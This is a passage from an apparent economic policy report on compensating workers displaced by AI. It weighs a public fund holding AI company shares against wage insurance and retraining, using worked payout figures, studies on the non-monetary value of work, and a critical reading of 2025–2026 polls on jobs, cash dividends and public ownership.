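| 20 million displaced workers | $7 trillion | $820 | $14,000 |

The 78 percent fall matches the drop in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index between March 2000 and October 2002. The index took about 15 years to recover.

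Even if AI shares rose 10 percent a year faster than inflation, the universal payment would take about 30 years to reach $15,000. At 20 percent, it would take 16. By then the companies, of which the fund owns half, would be worth about $255 trillion. That valuation is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which 30 years of AI leaves GDP only 35 percent higher than it would be without it.

Share prices may also move with job losses. If AI displaced twice as many people and doubled the value of the companies that make it, each displaced worker would still receive $28,000. A stake in AI companies therefore offers a hedge that a fixed training budget does not. But if the shares crashed for some other reason while 10 million people were out of work, the fund would pay them too little when they most needed the money.

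Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, illustrates how uncertain these values are. The company began the day valued at $1.5 trillion, amid fears of an AI bubble (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Its shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the $83 offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). A public fund that owned half of Anthropic would have lost about $130 billion between the opening price and the close, or $385 for every American.

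Payout rules can soften such swings. The U.S. Senate bill takes 5 percent of the fund's average value over a single year, using month-end prices, so a crash would cut the payout almost at once. Alaska averages over five years, so if its fund halved in value and stayed there, the yearly draw would fall by about a tenth of its original size in each of five years. The bill would also have the Treasury estimate the value of companies that have no market price, and these estimates can stay too high for some time after investors have lowered their own.

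### Shares that pay no cash

All the payments so far assume that the fund can turn 4 percent of its value into cash. Sanders's fund could not sell shares, so it would have to raise that cash from dividends alone. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, after a $974 million profit in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term contracts.

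At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a half stake in Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, and a 4 percent payout on it would be $30 billion a year. The other shareholders would receive the same dividend, so the company would have to pay out $60 billion in total. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the dividend would take nearly nine-tenths of its revenue. If the company had earned its second-quarter profit in every quarter of the year and paid it all out, the fund's half would have come to less than $6 per American.

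The loss may not last. Revenue had grown 47 percent in a single quarter, and Nolan notes that the business was still profitable excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which it will pay before any dividends. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. They benefit customers such as the clerk's old employer, in which the fund would have no stake.

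A fund that was allowed to sell shares could raise cash now. If it sold 4 percent of its remaining shares each year and prices only kept up with inflation, it would have 44 percent of its shares left after 20 years, and its inflation-adjusted payments would have fallen by the same proportion.

### Waiting 20 years

A government might prefer to let the fund grow first. If the shares returned 5 percent a year after inflation and the fund reinvested everything for 20 years, it would be worth $18.6 trillion, and a 4 percent payout would give everyone $2,190 a year. A fund that paid out 4 percent from the start would grow by 1 percent a year, and after 20 years it would be paying each person about $1,000 a year.

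Waiting costs each person about $18,000 in payments over the 20 years, and it takes about 14 more years of larger payments to make that up. A 30-year-old would break even at about 64 and a 60-year-old at about 94. The clerk would lose $300,000 in pay during the wait and receive nothing from the fund, whereas a six-month course could raise her earnings within a year or two.

The government could do both by paying only displaced workers at first. At the same 5 percent return, spending $51 billion a year to replace all the losses of the third scenario's 3.4 million workers would leave the fund with about $16.9 trillion after 20 years instead of $18.6 trillion, or about 9 percent less. This order suits the fourth scenario, because its job losses build up gradually over three decades and the universal payment would be largest when they were greatest. The plan would work only if AI companies paid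 out enough cash or the fund could sell shares.

### Starting small, or waiting for a trigger

Dynan and colleagues suggest two ways for Congress to act before it knows which scenario it is in. Congress could start now with a limited revival of the old trade programme and modest share purchases, then expand whichever proved necessary. Or it could write triggers into law, so that help for displaced workers would begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and share purchases would begin if the capital share rose above a set level.

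Dynan and colleagues consider the risk of buying a modest amount of shares with borrowed money to be limited. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 2 percent after inflation and earned 5 percent on the shares, it would gain $30 billion a year, or about $88 a person. If the shares then halved in value, the government would owe $500 billion more than they were worth, or about $1,470 a person.

A trigger suits wage insurance better than share purchases. Wage insurance needs little preparation and costs no more if it starts late. But investors would probably anticipate a rise in the capital share and bid up share prices beforehand. If AI shares had tripled by the time the trigger operated, the same money would buy a third as many. Training falls between the two, because funding can be delayed but good programmes take years to build, as the gap in results between Per Scholas and WorkAdvance's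 newer providers suggests.

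## Surveys and experiments on income, work and public support

A payment of $15,000 a year would restore the income of a clerk who had moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one. A worker who found no job might lose more than money. In the 1930s researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that had lost its industry in the Depression. One woman told them that she missed the factory for more than the pay, because a person stuck at home "isn't really alive". Retraining can restore the other benefits of work only if it leads to a job, and a dividend may not restore them.

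Comparing people with and without jobs is a poor way to measure that loss, because people out of work also have less money, and some may have been unhappier to begin with.

### Paid work against cash in a refugee camp

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* by running an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees, members of a persecuted minority from Myanmar, in camps in Bangladesh. The law bars these refugees from formal jobs, and only 11 percent had worked in the previous month.

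The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka ($5.30) a week for the same survey. The third group earned an average of 450 taka a week for about three days' work. They walked around their block four times each working day and marked on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day.

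Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. About 78 percent of the refugees had symptoms of depression at the start, and work lowered that share by 10 percentage points. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which they could not have faked to please an employer.

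After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work, and about 70 percent were willing to do it for no pay. Most of those people still chose the unpaid work when they could have earned up to 200 taka for answering a short survey instead. This group made up 55 percent of all the workers in the working paper's breakdown, though the paper's abstract gives 66 percent.

The benefit seems to have come from the work itself, because people felt worse the longer it had been since they last worked. Giving a random subset a printed calendar of working days made no difference. The clearest change was in how valuable people thought they were to their families. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they worked and tended to rank themselves lower when they only received cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

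Hussam and colleagues warn against extending these results to other settings. The refugees had very little else to do, and the job was light, useful and free of any threat of dismissal. A laid-off office worker in Ohio has more ways to fill her day, and her next job may be worse than the one the refugees had. An eight-week experiment with small payments also cannot show how a lifelong dividend would affect someone's sense of security. Nobody in the experiment took a training course, so it is unclear whether studying for a job has any of the same effect.

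It is still strong evidence that the same amount of money does not fully replace a job for people who want work and cannot get it. It also suggests that many people who received a dividend would still want jobs, though jobs would have to be available.

### Why unemployed Germans became happier when they retired

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, studied people whose daily lives hardly changed when they retired, although other people's expectations of them did. They used a yearly German survey from 1984 to 2009 that asked people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They followed 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring and about 2,100 who retired from a job, all aged 50 or over.

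| | Last year before retirement | First year of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The unemployed gained about a third of a point when they retired, although they had no more free time than before and only slightly more money. Hetschko and colleagues then adjusted for changes in health, income and family. Men with no earlier spells of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job. Women with no earlier spells gained almost nothing, while women with earlier spells gained about 0.36 points.

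Their explanation is a social norm. People of working age expect themselves to have a job, and others expect it of them, but nobody expects it of a pensioner. An unemployed man of 61 therefore no longer violates the norm once he calls himself retired. In a later poster, Hetschko and colleagues reported that the gain was larger for people who retired because of outside rules and not by choice. That makes it less likely that people retired when they were already starting to feel better.

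The study's conclusion that the norm alone explains the lasting harm of unemployment goes too far, because retirement also ends the pressure to look for work. People who had been searching gained somewhat more from retiring, though that estimate is imprecise. The researchers' summary on VoxEU is more cautious, calling the loss of identity the major part of the long-term harm.

The refugees felt better because they worked, and the Germans felt better without working, but the two results can be reconciled. Neither study found that a daily routine or being around other people explained much, and people in both seem to have cared most about whether they were doing what others expected of them.

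This suggests that early retirement could suit a clerk displaced by automation at 62 better than retraining would. A clerk of 35 would not be seen as retired, so a dividend would leave her with the same sense of falling short. That might change if job loss became common. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Australia, South Africa and Germany in which the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller where local unemployment was higher. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, thinks people may need to relearn the outlook of the English gentleman, who was respectable without a job. But norms may shift too slowly to help the first people to lose their jobs.

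### What $1,000 a month did for Americans

OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, ran the largest recent US study of cash payments. It enrolled 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois with incomes below $28,000, according to Futurism. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

Karoub (2024) reports in *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* that recipients' stress and mental health improved only in the first year, and that their physical health did not improve. Recipients also had less trouble affording food at first, but this gain had faded by the second and third years.

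The payments reduced work a little. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Their income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year, but they received $11,400 a year more than the control group, so they were still about $9,600 better off. Payments to 1,000 scattered people could not support local jobs the way Alaska's dividend may have.

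These recipients were poor, but most had not recently lost a career, and they knew the money would stop after three years. Worry about the end date may explain part of the fading. The trial also had no group that received a job instead of cash. Still, its results make it hard to argue that a dividend of this size would by itself repair the distress that follows displacement. The payments of $12,000 a year were about ten times what Alaska paid in 2026.

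### Polls on jobs and cash

People who value work for itself might prefer jobs to payments in polls. In 2025 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden who favours a job guarantee, reported the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. According to Dynan and colleagues, 67 percent thought such a future would be mostly bad, 21 percent mostly good, and 13 percent were not sure.

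The "bad" answer included the reason that "people need jobs to have purpose and dignity", and the "good" answer that people "could pursue what matters to them". Someone whose only fear was losing a pay cheque still had to choose the answer about dignity. The 67 percent therefore shows that most people dislike the prospect, but not how many dislike it out of concern for purpose and dignity.

Blue Rose then asked how people should get an income if there were very few jobs and plenty of goods. Of respondents, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job, 31 percent a universal monthly payment and 6 percent no general help, while 24 percent were unsure. Ramamurti reports that middle-aged people split almost evenly between jobs and cash, and that people who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned towards cash.

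The lead for jobs was far larger a few months later. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a survey of 6,594 people in March, 54 percent wanted the government to prioritize creating good-paying jobs, 17 percent chose direct income support, and 15 percent wanted no intervention.

The gap between jobs and cash grew from 8 points to 37, but the question had changed. The 2025 version described a world in which machines did nearly all the work, so a promise of jobs for everyone may have sounded unrealistic. The 2026 version was about job losses from AI in the present economy, and it offered "good-paying" jobs instead of a "public service/job program". It also described the cash as money to meet basic needs, which sounds more like welfare than a payment to every adult does. Any of these changes could have affected the answers, so the two surveys do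 not show that Americans turned against cash.

Retraining was not among the options in either question.

### Polls on owning AI companies

In the same 2025 survey, the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems was that every citizen should own an equal share. An even larger group wanted AI companies to share profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more supportive of private ownership, but more of them favoured broad sharing than private ownership.

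The best-known figure on ownership is that 69 percent of Americans support a law that would move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. It comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the polling company Verasight, which surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and split them at random into two groups. Support was 69 percent among the 849 people who read that "a Senator" had proposed the law and 64 percent among the 841 who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Chance alone could produce a five-point difference between groups of that size. Across both groups, support was about 66 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, mistakenly gives all 1,690 as the base for the 69 percent figure.

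Support was weaker than the headline suggests. Of those who read the unnamed version, only 21 percent supported the law strongly, while 48 percent supported it "somewhat". The question did not offer "not sure" as an answer. When Verasight offered that answer elsewhere in the same survey, a third or more of respondents usually chose it. If a third had chosen it on the ownership question, in equal proportions from supporters and opponents, support would have been about 46 percent, no longer a majority but still clearly ahead of opposition at about 21 percent.

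The question also did not mention that shareholders in these companies would lose part of the value of their shares, or that the government would gain votes on company boards. Respondents had already answered questions about AI-made biological weapons, cyberattacks and job losses, which may have made them more inclined to rein in the companies. Support also varied by age, with 81 percent of adults under 30 backing the unnamed proposal, compared with 62 percent of those aged 65 or over.

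### Polls on retraining

Support for training was highest in a poll of lower-wage workers, who might use it. HarrisX surveyed 3,048 of them online in October and November 2025 with Merit America, a charity that runs job training. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 67 percent wanted the government to provide job training to prepare workers for AI. About two-thirds of respondents earned less than $35,000 a year, so the result does not describe the whole country.

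Verasight surveyed 1,000 adults in early June 2026 for its self-sponsored poll, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). Respondents could choose any number of seven policies they would ask for. Support was 39.9 percent for a dividend for everyone, funded by taxing AI companies and data centres, 37.3 percent for free retraining, and 36.3 percent for easier access to unemployment benefits. With a margin of error of 3.1 points, the three are effectively tied.

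| Poll | Who answered | What they could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamurti, 2025 | 12,000 Americans | Guaranteed public job or universal cash, in a future with few jobs | 39% jobs, 31% cash |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 6,594 Americans | Create good jobs or pay people directly, in response to AI job losses | 54% jobs, 17% cash |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 849 adults | Support or oppose moving half of AI firms' stock to a public fund | 69% support |
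| Verasight, 3–8 June 2026 | 1,000 adults | Tick any of seven policies | 40% AI dividend, 37% retraining |
| Axios, late 2025 | 3,048 lower-wage workers | Whether the government should provide training for AI | 67% want it |

Support for a public stake or payment was 69 percent in one Verasight poll and 40 percent in the other, within the same month. One policy takes shares and the other levies taxes, but the question format probably matters more. People who have to answer yes or no will often say yes to something that sounds fair. Given a list, they may tick only the two or three ideas they care about most, and leaving a box empty does not mean they oppose the policy. The question format could also explain why training got 67 percent in one poll and 37 percent in the other.

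Verasight's list described the retraining as teaching workers "optimal and safe AI use". That would help a clerk who kept her job and had to learn new software, but one who had lost her job would need training for a different one. The 37 percent figure is weak evidence of how many people would pay for that second kind of training.

Supporters of public ownership also argue that voters would defend a dividend they thought they had earned. Dynan and colleagues point out that Social Security and Medicare have this protection because people see the benefits as something they worked for and most of the money goes to retirees. An AI dividend would go to people of working age whether or not they had ever had a job. A pollster could test whether the argument applies to an AI dividend, as Verasight did with Sanders's name, by describing the same $1,000 to half the sample as a return on shares they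 own and to the other half as a government payment.
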